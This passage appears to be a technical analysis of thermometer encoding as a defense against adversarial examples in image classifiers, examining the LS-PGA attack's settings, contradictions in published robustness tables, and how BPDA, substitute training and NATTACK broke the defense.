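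With more steps, LS-PGA has an advantage. In the toy problem where two pixels should differ, suppose the soft values start at 0.3 and 0.2. Both rise at first, but once the larger passes 0.5, the gradient for the other becomes negative, and small steps then move the two values in opposite directions to the maximum. Buckman and colleagues found LS-PGA strictly more powerful than DGA in all cases, and they used it for every attack on an encoded model.

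### The soft optimum and the hard choice

The temperature comes from the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, which Jang, Gu and Poole published in 2016. Maddison, Mnih and Teh independently published it the same year as the "Concrete distribution". Both groups wanted to train networks that make random choices among categories. A program can draw a category with the right probabilities by adding random Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each probability and picking the category with the largest result. Picking the largest has no useful gradient, so both groups replaced that step with a softmax, whose output approaches a one-hot vector as the temperature approaches zero.

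LS-PGA uses the softmax and temperature from Gumbel-softmax without the Gumbel noise, so its only randomness is in the starting logits. In Gumbel-softmax training at a low temperature, fresh noise at each step produces many nearly hard choices, and the optimizer improves the average result over them. LS-PGA instead optimizes a single mixture, which need not be close to a hard choice until the end.

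Because a deep network is not linear, a mixture of levels can have a higher loss than any of the levels in it. This could not happen if the loss were linear in the code, since the loss of a mixture would then be the weighted average of the losses of its levels. Suppose that, for a pixel with two allowed levels and weight $p$ on one of them, the loss is $4p(1-p)$. The loss peaks at 1 for an even mixture and is 0 at both real levels. Small steps lead the attacker to the even mixture, but the attacker must finally choose one real level, which returns the loss to 0.

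The attack could lose a lot of progress across a whole image even if each pixel contributes only a little. A pixel with weights of 0.56 and 0.44 shifts by 0.44 of a level when its code becomes hard. Thousands of pixels shift this way, so the network receives an image quite different from the one the attacker optimized. The network also wasn't trained on soft codes, so its gradients there may not resemble its gradients at real codes.

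A comparison by Athalye and colleagues suggests that this matters in practice. They attacked thermometer-encoded networks with a smooth substitute for the encoding, and the attack was many times less effective when they used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes than when they used it only in the backward pass. BPDA runs the true encoding forward, so it computes gradients at images that the network can receive. This is only indirect evidence about LS-PGA, because their substitute was not its softmax, but LS-PGA also uses a smooth substitute in the forward pass.

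### How far the published settings let a pixel move

For CIFAR-10, Buckman and colleagues report a step size of 0.01, seven steps and one random restart. The step size is the same in the 2017 workshop version and the conference paper. These settings imply a surprisingly weak attack, whatever the network.

In seven steps of 0.01, a logit can move by at most 0.07. When a pixel has two allowed levels, one logit rises whenever the other falls, so the gap between them can change by at most 0.14. The starting gap is the difference between two independent standard normal numbers, which is itself normal with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The probability that the attack can reverse the starting order is therefore

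$$P\big(|u_a - u_b| \le 0.14\big) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.14}{\sqrt{2}}\right) - 1 \approx 0.08$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Only about 8% of such pixels can change their random starting choice.

For example, a CIFAR-10 pixel at 0.49 may stay in level 8 of 16 or rise to level 9. If level 9 is the harmful one and the logits start at 0.8 for level 8 and −0.3 for level 9, seven steps in the right direction bring them to 0.73 and −0.23. The pixel stays in level 8, and the attack would need 56 steps in total to move it.

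Half of the pixels start at the more harmful level by chance. If the direction of harm stays the same throughout the attack, it moves about another 4% of pixels to that level, for a total of 54%. Repeating the calculation with other step sizes shows how much the result depends on step size.

| Step size | Largest change in the gap after 7 steps | Pixels that can change their starting choice | Pixels that can end at the more harmful level |
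|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.8% | 50.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 8% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 68% | 84% |
| 1 | 14 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

If all pixels mattered equally and their effects added up, an attack in which 54% of the choices hurt the classifier and 46% helped it would achieve about 8% of the worst possible shift. In the linear example at the start, the worst-case perturbation lowered a score of 2 by 4.8, so this attack would lower it by about 0.4 and leave the prediction unchanged.

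The other datasets allow somewhat more movement. On SVHN, with ten steps, a pixel with two allowed levels has an 11% chance of being able to switch. On MNIST, with 40 steps, each logit can move by up to 0.4. A black MNIST pixel has five allowed levels under a budget of 0.3, and the attack could give the most harmful one the highest logit at most 43% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

All of this is inferred from the printed settings, not the code. Buckman and colleagues promised to release their source code, and Athalye and colleagues published a re-implementation. Either program may use a larger step or draw the starting logits from a narrower distribution, in which case the figure of 8% would not apply to it. Checking the step size and the starting distribution in each program would test the inference.

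Some evidence suggests that the step was larger than the printed value. Rakin and colleagues ran LS-PGA on MNIST with seven steps of size 1, a hundred times that value, though they may have chosen this size themselves rather than taken it from existing code. The networks that Athalye and colleagues attacked provide stronger evidence. Those trained against LS-PGA kept some accuracy under the stronger BPDA attack, while those trained on clean images kept none. Training on almost random changes of level would be unlikely to produce such a difference, so the attack in the re-implementation was probably stronger than the printed settings allow. Even so, Athalye and colleagues call LS-PGA "comparatively weak" and say this is why the networks trained against it failed to withstand BPDA.

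### A temperature that decays by growing

Buckman and colleagues describe the temperature as decaying exponentially, but their update rule multiplies it by δ at every step, and they set δ to 1.2, which would make the temperature rise. The pseudocode of Rakin and colleagues follows the same rule, starting from a temperature of 1. However, this pseudocode is weak evidence of what anyone ran, because its main loop contains no gradient step and their text describes δ as the attack step.

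Perhaps the program stores the inverse temperature and multiplies the logits by it. Multiplying the inverse by 1.2 would then lower the temperature, as described, and only the printed formula would be wrong. This would also match the usual practice with Gumbel-softmax, where the temperature starts high and falls.

The two readings describe very different attacks. For a pixel with two allowed levels whose logits are 1.1 apart, the weights are 75% and 25% at a temperature of 1. After seven divisions by 1.2, the temperature is 0.28 and the weights are 98% and 2%, so the soft code is nearly hard and choosing a single level at the end changes it little. After seven multiplications, the temperature is 3.6 and the weights are 58% and 42%. The attacker would be optimizing a blend of levels that becomes less like a real image at every step, and the gap between the soft optimum and the hard choice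 would widen.

Over the 40 steps used for MNIST, a rising temperature reaches about 1,470, which makes the weights of all allowed levels practically equal whatever the logits are. A falling temperature reaches about 0.0007, and with a gap of 1.1, the gradient becomes so small after about 25 steps that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero and the logits stop changing.

Buckman and colleagues report that taking more than 40 steps on MNIST made no difference to accuracy. This would normally suggest that the attack had converged on the worst image it could find, but the temperature schedule could also make accuracy level off, even if far more harmful images lay within the budget. A falling temperature could freeze the logits well before the attack converged, and a rising one could leave the attacker repeating the same step at nearly the same uniform blend.

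The step-size calculation, at least, is the same under both readings. Dividing all the logits by a positive temperature does not change which one is highest. With two allowed levels, it also leaves the sign of the gradient unchanged for given scores, and the limit of 0.01 per step applies at any temperature.

### Step sizes a thousandfold apart

Buckman and colleagues also varied the settings of LS-PGA on MNIST, and the results barely changed over a thousandfold range of step sizes. They could reasonably take this as a sign that their attack did not need careful tuning. If every step size in the range is large enough to find the most harmful levels, accuracy under attack should be about the same for all of them.

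The arithmetic makes that explanation hard to accept. A range this wide should include both steps too small to overcome most of the random starting choices and steps large enough to overwrite them. If both lead to the same accuracy, the optimization has added little to the random start, perhaps because the gradients at soft images are a poor guide to which hard levels are harmful. That would be a form of gradient masking, and a larger step would only move the pixels faster in useless directions.

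A more favorable explanation is specific to MNIST, where the first layer's response after adversarial training was almost flat near black and near white. If every allowed level has the same effect on the network, choosing among them carefully does no more harm than choosing at random, and the step size cannot matter. The network would then be robust to these changes, and the weakness of the attack would hardly affect the result. This explanation could not fully account for networks trained on clean images, since white-box attacks at the same budget reduced the accuracy of those with encoded inputs to zero.

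A simple control would help separate these explanations. An attacker can run LS-PGA with a step size of zero, which leaves every pixel at its random starting level, and compare the network's accuracy with its accuracy under the full attack. If the two match, the attacker can try a method that needs no gradients from the encoded network, such as a transfer attack. A large drop in accuracy under the transfer attack would show that the perturbation budget allows adversarial images that LS-PGA fails to find.

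## Reported robustness of thermometer-encoded networks, and contradictions in the same tables

Buckman and colleagues compared four kinds of input on MNIST and CIFAR-10: ordinary pixel values, values rounded to 16 levels, 16-level one-hot codes and 16-level thermometer codes. For each kind, they trained one network on clean images and another on adversarial examples. They generated the adversarial training examples with PGD for networks with ordinary inputs and with LS-PGA for encoded networks.

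The MNIST model was a convolutional network, and the models for the color datasets were Wide ResNets, deep image classifiers with more channels per layer than usual. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST, 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.047 (about 12 shades out of 255) on SVHN. The attack settings were the same for training, white-box tests and transfer tests.

### CIFAR-10 and the 79.16% figure

The paper became known for its CIFAR-10 results. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

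| Training images | Input | No attack | One step | Seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ordinary | 94.29 | 46.15 | 1.66 |
| Clean | Rounded | 93.49 | 43.89 | 3.57 |
| Clean | One-hot | 93.26 | 52.07 | 53.11 |
| Clean | Thermometer | 94.22 | 48.50 | 50.50 |
| Adversarial | Ordinary | 87.67 | 59.70 | 41.78 |
| Adversarial | Rounded | 85.75 | 53.53 | 42.09 |
| Adversarial | One-hot | 88.67 | 68.76 | 67.83 |
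| Adversarial | Thermometer | 89.88 | 80.96 | 79.16 |

In their abstract, Buckman and colleagues compare the 79.16% with the 50.00% published by Mądry and colleagues, a gain of 29 points. Buckman and colleagues also replicated that baseline and reached 41.78%, which would make the gain 37 points. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, so a difference in network size may explain part of the gap between the two baselines.

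The abstract describes these figures as accuracy "under the strongest known white-box attack". This was already untrue for the baseline, since twenty steps of PGD had reduced its accuracy to 45.8%.

Adversarial training normally lowers accuracy on clean images, and the thermometer network also lost less than the ordinary one, 4.3 points compared with 6.6. Buckman and colleagues presented high clean accuracy as a strength of the encoding, and their plots show encoded networks becoming robust sooner during training. Both observations are consistent with a better input format, but also with a training attack too mild to force the network to change much.

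### MNIST and CIFAR-100

The abstract reports an improvement on MNIST from 93.20% to 94.30%, but the 94.30% belongs to the one-hot network. The thermometer network scored 94.02%, below the network with rounded inputs (94.23%), and the replicated baseline scored 93.30%. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so the one-hot network classified only seven more images correctly than the network with rounded inputs. All four networks trained on clean images scored zero under the iterated attack. The baseline is high here too, because Mądry and colleagues reported just over 89% accuracy for their best MNIST network under the strongest attacks they tried.

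Training on a mix of clean and adversarial images gave similar numbers. With thermometer codes, white-box accuracy rose from 92.62% at four levels to 94.62% at 64, which is higher than the figure in the abstract. Changing LS-PGA's step size from 1 to 0.001 raised accuracy for 16-level thermometer codes by only 0.14 points, from 93.74% to 93.88%. Adversarial training accounts for nearly all of the robustness, and every kind of input is within about a point of the others, so the MNIST results are little evidence of whether thermometer codes help.

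CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but sorts them into 100 classes. Under the white-box attack, networks trained on clean images scored 0% with ordinary inputs and about 16.5% with either code. After training on a mix of clean and adversarial images, the workshop version of the paper lists 6.02% for ordinary inputs, 23.35% for one-hot codes and 26.85% for thermometer codes. (The conference version has slightly higher figures for the two codes.)

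However, the CIFAR-100 baseline looks broken. Adversarial examples computed on an undefended network reduced the baseline's accuracy to 7.46%, although adversarial training was supposed to make it resist such examples. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had 85.60% accuracy in the corresponding test. The two baselines were trained somewhat differently, but a gap this large suggests that adversarial training barely worked on CIFAR-100, so a large gain over that baseline is not very informative.

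### Gradient masking and its symptoms

Gradient masking could produce high accuracy under attack even if many images within the perturbation budget fool the network. Athalye and colleagues distinguish masking that a network learns, for example by adjusting its weights until gradients point the wrong way, from masking that the designer builds in. They call the built-in kind "obfuscated gradients" and count thermometer encoding as an example.

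They list five symptoms that an evaluation can check for:

- A single-step attack does more damage than an iterated one. The iterated attack should be stronger, so it has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack, which has no access to the target's gradients, does more damage than a white-box attack. A transfer attack is one kind of black-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the image entirely, so accuracy should fall to zero.
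- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 or more tries, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Athalye and colleagues caution that some cases of masking may not show these signs. They found no sign of masking in plain adversarial training, and they note that Mądry and colleagues had run all five checks on it.

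The published CIFAR-10 figures for thermometer encoding allow only two comparisons, one-step with multi-step attacks and transfer with white-box attacks. Buckman and colleagues report no random search, and they varied the perturbation budget only on MNIST. Accuracy there collapsed just beyond a budget of 0.3, which shows that a larger budget did help the attacker, as it should.

### When one step beats seven

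Among networks trained on clean images, the one-step attack reduced the thermometer network's accuracy to 48.50%, while the seven-step attack reduced it only to 50.50%. The one-hot network shows the same reversal, with 52.07% after one step and 53.11% after seven. These differences are small, one or two hundred images out of 10,000, but the seven-step attack should lower accuracy more than the one-step attack. For the network with ordinary inputs, accuracy fell from 46.15% with one step to 1.66% with seven.

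Adversarial training restored the expected order, in which seven attack steps do more damage than one, but only barely for the encoded networks. The six extra steps lowered accuracy by 1.8 points for the thermometer network and 0.9 for the one-hot network, compared with 17.9 for the ordinary network. The encoded networks may have become so robust that a better search could find few additional adversarial examples. The small LS-PGA steps discussed earlier are a simpler explanation. If seven of them can rarely move a pixel from its random starting level, they have little chance of improving on a single step.

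### Transfer attacks beat the white-box attack

The transfer results are harder to explain away. Each row below gives the accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under attack. The last three columns use adversarial examples generated against other adversarially trained networks.

| Input of the target | White-box | From ordinary | From one-hot | From thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
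| Ordinary | 41.78 | 67.0 | 50.09 | 71.03 |
| Rounded | 42.09 | 72.52 | 72.29 | 79.43 |
| One-hot | 67.83 | 61.92 | 60.02 | 72.89 |
| Thermometer | 79.16 | 67.96 | 67.43 | 77.68 |

The white-box attack is the strongest in its row for ordinary and rounded inputs, as expected, but the weakest for the thermometer network. An attacker without access to the thermometer network's weights reduced its accuracy to 67.96%, 11 points below the white-box result, by computing perturbations on an ordinary network. Athalye and colleagues cite this reversal as evidence that the encoding shatters gradients. Even LS-PGA did slightly better when the attacker ran it on a different thermometer network and transferred the result.

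A white-box attacker can do everything a transfer attacker can, including training a substitute network. The network's accuracy against the best white-box attacker is therefore at most 67.43%, the lowest figure in its row. No new attack is needed to see that 79.16% overstates the network's white-box robustness.

It could be lower still, because an attacker can run several attacks on each image and keep whichever succeeds. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring defenses this way. The published averages do not show how often the attacks succeed on the same images, but they do give limits. Take the white-box attack together with the transfer attack from the ordinary network, and suppose that the 10.12% of images misclassified without any attack stay misclassified. The white-box attack then fools the network on a further 10.72% of images and the transfer attack on a further 21.92%. If no image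 appears in both groups, the combined accuracy is

$$100 - 10.12 - 10.72 - 21.92 = 57.24\%$$

and if the smaller group lies entirely within the larger, it is 67.96%.

Both numbers are above the baseline's 50.00%, by 7 to 18 points, but that gap may not be a real improvement. The baseline was measured under a white-box attack that works, and the thermometer network has not yet been tested against one. Comparing the two networks under the same kind of attack is fairer. Under transfer from an ordinary, adversarially trained network, the thermometer network scored 67.96% and the ordinary one 67.0%.

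Buckman and colleagues give identical figures, 67.0% and 85.60%, for the network of Mądry and colleagues and for their own replication of it, so they probably copied the published numbers instead of measuring them again. Mądry and colleagues reported 64.2% for a seven-step transfer attack of this kind. The thermometer network's advantage is therefore between one and four points, instead of the 29 in the abstract.

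In Buckman and colleagues' own results, rounding mostly beat thermometer encoding under transfer attacks. The rounded network scored 72.52% under the attack from the ordinary network, almost five points more than the thermometer network. It also scored higher for four of the five other source networks. The ranking reversed under white-box attack, where the thermometer network scored 37 points higher.

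### More levels, larger contradictions

Buckman and colleagues also varied the number of levels on CIFAR-10, using adversarial training throughout. The last column below subtracts the transfer result from the white-box result, so a positive number means the transfer attack was more effective.

| Thermometer levels | No attack | White-box | Transfer from ordinary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
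| 4 | 84.47 | 61.88 | 72.96 | −11.08 |
| 8 | 85.17 | 67.23 | 71.11 | −3.88 |
| 16 | 89.88 | 79.16 | 67.96 | 11.20 |
| 32 | 90.30 | 72.91 | 59.32 | 13.59 |
| 64 | 89.95 | 69.37 | 51.82 | 17.55 |

The difference grows with every doubling of the number of levels. With four or eight levels, the transfer attack is the weaker of the two attacks, as is normal. At 16 levels the order reverses, and at 64 a transfer attack cuts the accuracy from 69.37% to 51.82%. The reversal is milder with one-hot codes, where the transfer attack is stronger at 16 and 32 levels and the two attacks are practically tied at 64.

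Buckman and colleagues write that networks with fewer levels were more robust, probably because wider levels absorb more perturbations. The transfer column fits this explanation well. With a budget of 0.031, an attacker can push only 19% of the 256 shades into a different level when there are four levels, 44% when there are eight and 93% when there are 16. With more levels than that, the code also records the size of the change more finely, so more of a perturbation designed for another network remains after encoding.

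The explanation conflicts with the white-box column, where accuracy rises from four levels to 16 and then falls. If the lower of the two results is the better estimate, the 16-level network no longer has a clear lead, scoring 67.96% against 67.23% for eight levels. The encoding appears to do harm at 64 levels, because the ordinary network kept 64% to 67% of its accuracy under comparable transfer attacks.

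### Rounding as a built-in control

A thermometer network scored 50.50% under attack, while an ordinary one scored 1.66%. The thermometer network was trained only on clean images, so the encoding must be responsible for the difference, either by making the network more robust or by making the attack weaker.

Rounding to 16 levels and thermometer encoding at 16 levels sort pixels into the same intervals, so rounded values and thermometer codes correspond one to one and carry the same information. Any perturbation that disappears in one format also disappears in the other. Yet the network with rounded inputs scored 3.57%, only 1.9 points more than the network with ordinary inputs. The loss of small perturbations therefore does not explain the other 47 points of the thermometer-encoded network's gain.

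Two explanations remain. Separate weights for each level might have let the network learn a less linear and more robust response, as Buckman and colleagues hoped, or the attack on the thermometer network might have been less effective.

Buckman and colleagues used different attacks on the rounded and encoded networks, so the 47-point gap is between two attacks as well as two input formats. They attacked the encoded networks with LS-PGA. Unmodified PGD gets no gradient through a rounding step, so it would have left the rounded network's accuracy high. That accuracy fell to 3.57%, so they must have passed the gradient across the rounding step, perhaps by ignoring that step when computing gradients, but they do not explain how.

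Transfer attacks remove this difference because they test both networks on the same adversarial images. Buckman and colleagues attacked the two clean-trained networks with examples from six sources. Accuracy ranged from 45.37% to 70.54% for the rounded network and from 51.03% to 80.33% for the thermometer network. On average, the thermometer network was less than five percentage points more accurate, and for one source it was slightly less accurate.

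The rounded network kept at least 45% accuracy against every transferred attack, even though adversarial examples existed for nearly all of its test images, so moderate transfer accuracy is weak evidence of robustness. A thermometer network with similar transfer accuracy could be just as vulnerable. These figures alone don't prove that it was, but they leave very little support for the idea that the encoding made it robust.

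### The difficult case of SVHN

The largest reversal is on SVHN, where the adversarially trained thermometer network had 94.77% accuracy under the white-box attack, three points below its accuracy on clean images. Under a transfer attack from an ordinary, adversarially trained network, its accuracy was 48.67%.

The ordinary baseline shows the same reversal, which weakens what looks like the most damning result in the paper. The baseline scored 59.63% under white-box PGD and 46.77% under the transfer attack, although its input has no discrete step to block the gradient. It may have learned to mask its gradients during training. The transferred images are also suspect, because they reduced all six SVHN networks to between 41% and 49%, whether or not those networks had received adversarial training. If an error had let these images exceed the budget, for example, the reversal would provide no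 evidence about thermometer codes.

Adversarial examples made on an ordinary network trained on clean images provide a cleaner comparison. White-box attacks normally do more damage than these transferred examples, and on SVHN this held for the baseline, which scored 81.24% on the transferred examples and 59.63% under white-box attack. But the thermometer network scored 84.97% on the transferred examples, almost ten points below its score under LS-PGA, which had full access to its weights. Examples from an undefended network are usually weak against an adversarially trained one, and on CIFAR-10 they barely affected the thermometer network.

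## How substitute gradients broke thermometer encoding

The transfer attacks showed that the claimed 79.16% was too high, but not by how much, because they used perturbations designed for other networks. Measuring the gap required a working white-box attack, which Athalye and colleagues built by leaving PGD unchanged except at the step where the gradient disappears.

### Backward pass differentiable approximation

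Rounding is the easiest case. A rounded image looks much like the original, $T(x) \approx x$, so when computing gradients the attacker can treat the rounding step as if it did nothing. A step that does nothing has a slope of 1. If $F$ is the network behind the rounding step, the chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_x L(F(T(x))) \approx \nabla_z L(F(z)) \,\Big|_{z = T(x)}$$

The attacker rounds the image, computes the network's ordinary gradient at the rounded image, and applies the resulting step to the unrounded image.

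With eight allowed values, a pixel at 0.49 rounds to 3/7, and its true gradient is zero. The attacker instead computes the gradient as if rounding had a slope of 1. If the loss would rise with the rounded value, the attacker raises the original pixel by 2/255, to about 0.498. The pixel still rounds to 3/7, so the network's output doesn't change, but the attacker keeps the unrounded value. The next step takes it to about 0.506, which rounds to 4/7. The rounding function never has a slope of 1 at any point, but its average slope is 1 because its output rises from 0 to 1 as the pixel does. Researchers had used the same trick since 2013 to train networks with hard thresholds, under the name "straight-through estimator".

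Thermometer encoding needs something more general, because it turns one number into $k$ bits and no identity function has that shape. In BPDA, the attacker chooses a differentiable substitute that takes the same input as the true encoder, gives an output of the same shape and changes in roughly the same way. Each iteration then has four steps:

1. Encode the current image with the true encoder and run the network on the result.
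2. Backpropagate the loss as far as the code, which gives one gradient for each bit.
3. Multiply each bit's gradient by the slope of the substitute for that bit, and add up the products for each pixel.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step on the pixels and project the image back into the budget.

BPDA can replace steps other than the first one in the network. Athalye and colleagues note that it also helps when a step is differentiable but its gradient isn't useful for the attack. Because each gradient is approximate, BPDA often needs more iterations than plain PGD. Their experiments used between 100 and 10,000, compared with seven in the original evaluation.

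Working with pixel values also avoids the problem of LS-PGA's small steps. With 16 levels and a budget of 8 shades, a pixel can reach any boundary within its budget in four steps of 2 shades.

### A ramp for each thermometer bit

Athalye and colleagues use the complementary form of the thermometer code, in which bit $m$ is 1 when the pixel value $x$ exceeds the threshold $m/k$. Their substitute replaces each bit with the difference between the pixel and the threshold, clipped to the range from 0 to 1:

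$$\hat\tau(x)_m = \min\!\big(\max(x - m/k,\; 0),\; 1\big)$$

Rounding this ramp up gives the right code. They write that the floor function, which rounds down, recovers the true bit, but it would turn every bit into 0. The lowest threshold is $1/k$ and no pixel exceeds 1, so the pixel value minus the threshold is always below 1. This slip doesn't affect the attack, which uses only the slope of the ramp.

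That slope is 1 when the pixel is above the threshold and 0 when it is below. If $g_m$ is the gradient of the loss for bit $m$, the gradient for the pixel is therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \approx \sum_{m=1}^{k} g_m\, \frac{d\hat\tau(x)_m}{dx} = \sum_{m\,:\,x > m/k} g_m$$

In other words, the attacker adds up the gradients of all the bits that are currently 1. With three levels, the thresholds are 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and there are only three cases:

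| Pixel value | True code | Substitute gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/3 | 000 | 0 |
| Above 1/3, up to 2/3 | 100 | $g_1$ |
| Above 2/3 | 110 | $g_1 + g_2$ |

Suppose a pixel is at 0.7, the budget is 0.1, and the bit gradients are $g_1 = 0.2$ and $g_2 = 0.5$. The gradients sum to 0.7, so the attacker raises the pixel. This is the right choice because only bit 2 can change within the budget, and turning it off would lower the loss by an estimated 0.5.

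If $g_1$ is −0.8 instead, the sum becomes −0.3, and the attacker lowers the pixel past 2/3 and turns off bit 2, which is the wrong move. This happens because bit 1's gradient outweighs bit 2's, even though only bit 2 can change within the budget. The attacker also has no gradient for very dark pixels, because every slope is 0 below the first threshold. With 16 levels, this affects the 16 darkest of the 256 shades.

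A ramp that rises only near its own threshold would avoid both faults, and the code that Athalye and colleagues ran may differ from their published formula. Either way, a poor gradient can only make the defense look stronger than it is. It can cause the attacker to miss adversarial examples, but it can't produce false ones, because the attacker runs every candidate image through the true encoder and network.

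### A weighted average of codewords

Chen and colleagues use a different substitute for rounding. Call the allowed pixel values codewords, $c_1$ to $c_k$. True rounding picks the nearest codeword. The substitute takes an average of all of them, with more weight on the nearer ones:

$$g(x) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t\, e^{-\alpha |x - c_t|}}{\sum_{t=1}^{k} e^{-\alpha |x - c_t|}}$$

The sharpness α controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. As α grows, the weight concentrates on the nearest codeword and the average approaches true rounding.

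On MNIST, they set α to 10. With the two codewords 0 and 1, a pixel at 0.4 is 0.4 from the first and 0.6 from the second. The raw weights are $e^{-4}$ and $e^{-6}$, or 88% and 12% of the total, so the substitute has a value of 0.12 and a slope of about 2.1, whereas both are 0 for true rounding. A much larger α would approximate rounding better, but the gradient would disappear again. At α = 1,000, the second codeword's share would be about $e^{-200}$, which 32-bit arithmetic treats as zero.

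For the color datasets they set the sharpness α to 0.1, which makes sense only if pixel values run from 0 to 255, where it has the same effect as 25.5 on a 0-to-1 scale. If the values ran from 0 to 1, an α of 0.1 would give the two codewords in the example nearly equal weights, and the substitute would hardly depend on the pixel.

For plain rounding, this refinement does not change the steps PGD takes in exact arithmetic. As a pixel's value rises, it gets closer to every codeword above it and further from every codeword below, so the average rises too. The slope is therefore positive, like the identity's, and PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. The two substitutes can lead to different steps when each codeword is a whole color, because raising the red value may then bring the pixel closer to a codeword with a different green or blue value. Chen and colleagues reused their substitute for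 codebooks of that kind.

### Keeping the true encoder in the forward pass

Replacing the encoder with its substitute in both the forward and backward passes, then running plain PGD on the resulting smooth network, is simpler but far less effective against thermometer networks than using the substitute only in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found the simpler attack completely ineffective against PixelDefend, a defense that cleans each image with a generative model before classifying it.

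In the three-level example, an input of 0.7 has the true code 1, 1, 0, but the ramps have the values 0.37, 0.03 and 0. Suppose a first-layer unit has weights of 2 and −3 for the first two bits, followed by a rectifier. With the true code, the sum is 2 − 3 = −1, so the rectifier outputs 0 and no gradient passes through it. With the ramps, the sum is about 0.63, so the unit is active and passes a gradient back. An attacker who used the ramps in the forward pass would therefore be following a gradient through a unit that is off for the real image.

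Across thousands of pixels and many layers, such errors add up until the attacker is in effect attacking a different network. The attacker might fool that network completely with an image that the real one still classifies correctly. In BPDA, the attacker computes every activation and every bit gradient from a real code, and approximates only the last step of the backward pass, from the code to the pixel. Errors in that step don't accumulate across iterations in the same way, because each iteration starts with a new pass through the true encoder.

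### The results on CIFAR-10

Without adversarial training, thermometer encoding gave no measurable protection. LS-PGA had left such a network with 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced that to 0% at the same budget, and to 1% at a budget of 0.015.

Athalye and colleagues re-implemented the combination of thermometer encoding and adversarial training, and discussed the defense with Aurko Roy, one of its authors. Their network scored 80% under LS-PGA, matching the original claim, which is good evidence that they had built it correctly. BPDA then reduced its accuracy to 30%. The ordinary adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, with no encoding, kept 47%.

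The summary table lists 0% for thermometer encoding alone. The defense behind the headline claim of 80% has a corresponding figure of 30%.

Athalye and colleagues attacked thermometer encoding only on CIFAR-10, because they skipped MNIST for any defense whose authors also claimed robustness on a harder dataset. It was one of nine defenses in their study, all from ICLR 2018 and all claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. They could not reduce the claimed robustness of the other two, which were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a closely related method.

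### Training against a weak attack

The encoded network ended up 17 points behind the ordinary one, although both went through adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of LS-PGA as a training attack. If LS-PGA finds only levels that raise the loss little more than random ones would, training mostly teaches the network to tolerate random level changes. The loss on the worst-case images can then stay high throughout training, much as it did for networks trained with FGSM at large budgets.

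Training against LS-PGA still helped, raising accuracy under BPDA from 0% to 30%. But ordinary PGD works well on a network without an encoder, so adversarial training on such a network uses a much better inner attack for the same number of steps.

Another possible explanation is that the encoding itself makes a network harder to defend. Training a thermometer network against BPDA would settle the question. Chen and colleagues ran a close equivalent, rounding pixels to 16 values instead of using thermometer codes. After adversarial retraining on rounded images, their CIFAR-10 network scored 47.18% under BPDA, compared with 45.50% under PGD for the adversarially trained network without rounding. Rounding pixels to 16 values therefore doesn't reduce robustness when the training attack works, which supports the explanation of Athalye and colleagues. The experiment can't rule out that giving each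 thermometer bit a separate weight does some harm.

### Imitating the defended network

BPDA needs a hand-designed substitute, and the published one is crude. Attacks that need no gradient through the encoder provide an independent check. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (Hashemi, Cusack and Keller, 2018) presented the first. Its attacker knows nothing about the defense, the weights or the training data, and can only submit images and read the network's raw class scores.

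The attacker makes eight copies of the test images, adds random noise of increasing strength, and records the defended network's scores for all of them. The attacker then trains a second, ordinary network to reproduce those scores. Strong noise pushes many pixels across level boundaries, so the second network learns how the scores respond to changes large enough to alter the encoding. This network has no encoder, so the attacker can use its gradients in the normal way, checking each perturbed image against the defended network.

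Training the imitation on noisy copies let the attack use smaller perturbations. In a trial on MNIST, their average Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) was 1.57 with the noisy copies and 3.10 without them. A white-box attack needed 1.25.

Hashemi and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained thermometer network that Athalye and colleagues had released. Using four imitation networks, they fooled it on all 100 images they tried, each of which it had classified correctly before the attack. With only one imitation network, they fooled it on 96 to 99 of the images.

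This does not mean that the network has zero robust accuracy at the original budget. Their attacker kept the Euclidean length of the perturbation small and set no limit on any one pixel. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by the full 8/255, the length is

$$\sqrt{3072} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 1.74$$

The average perturbation in the successful attack had a length of 2.79, about 1.6 times the maximum the budget allows. The result shows that an outsider can recover useful gradients from the defended network, but it is weak evidence about the network's accuracy within the 0.031 budget.

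They also tried an older attack of the same type, in which the attacker sees only the predicted labels. At 8/255 it fooled the network on only 1% of images, so this test alone would have made the defense look nearly perfect. Even at 64/255, where people can hardly recognize the pictures, the attack fooled the network on only 69%.

### Searching with random samples

*NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) stayed within the original budget. Its attack searches for a region of the budget where most images are adversarial, rather than for a single adversarial image. The search starts with a normal distribution around the original image. In each round, the attacker draws 300 samples, clips them to the budget, runs them through the real defended network, and measures how far the correct class leads the highest-scoring wrong class. The center of the distribution then moves towards the samples where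 that lead was small. This continues for up to 600 rounds, or 180,000 evaluations of the network per image.

Averaging the loss over noisy samples smooths out the staircase. If a pixel is at 0.49 and the nearest level boundary is at 0.5, moving the pixel slightly doesn't change its encoding. But if the attacker adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 31% of the samples cross the boundary, and moving the pixel to 0.495 before adding the noise raises that to about 40%. The average loss therefore changes smoothly as the pixel moves, even though the loss of any single image jumps.

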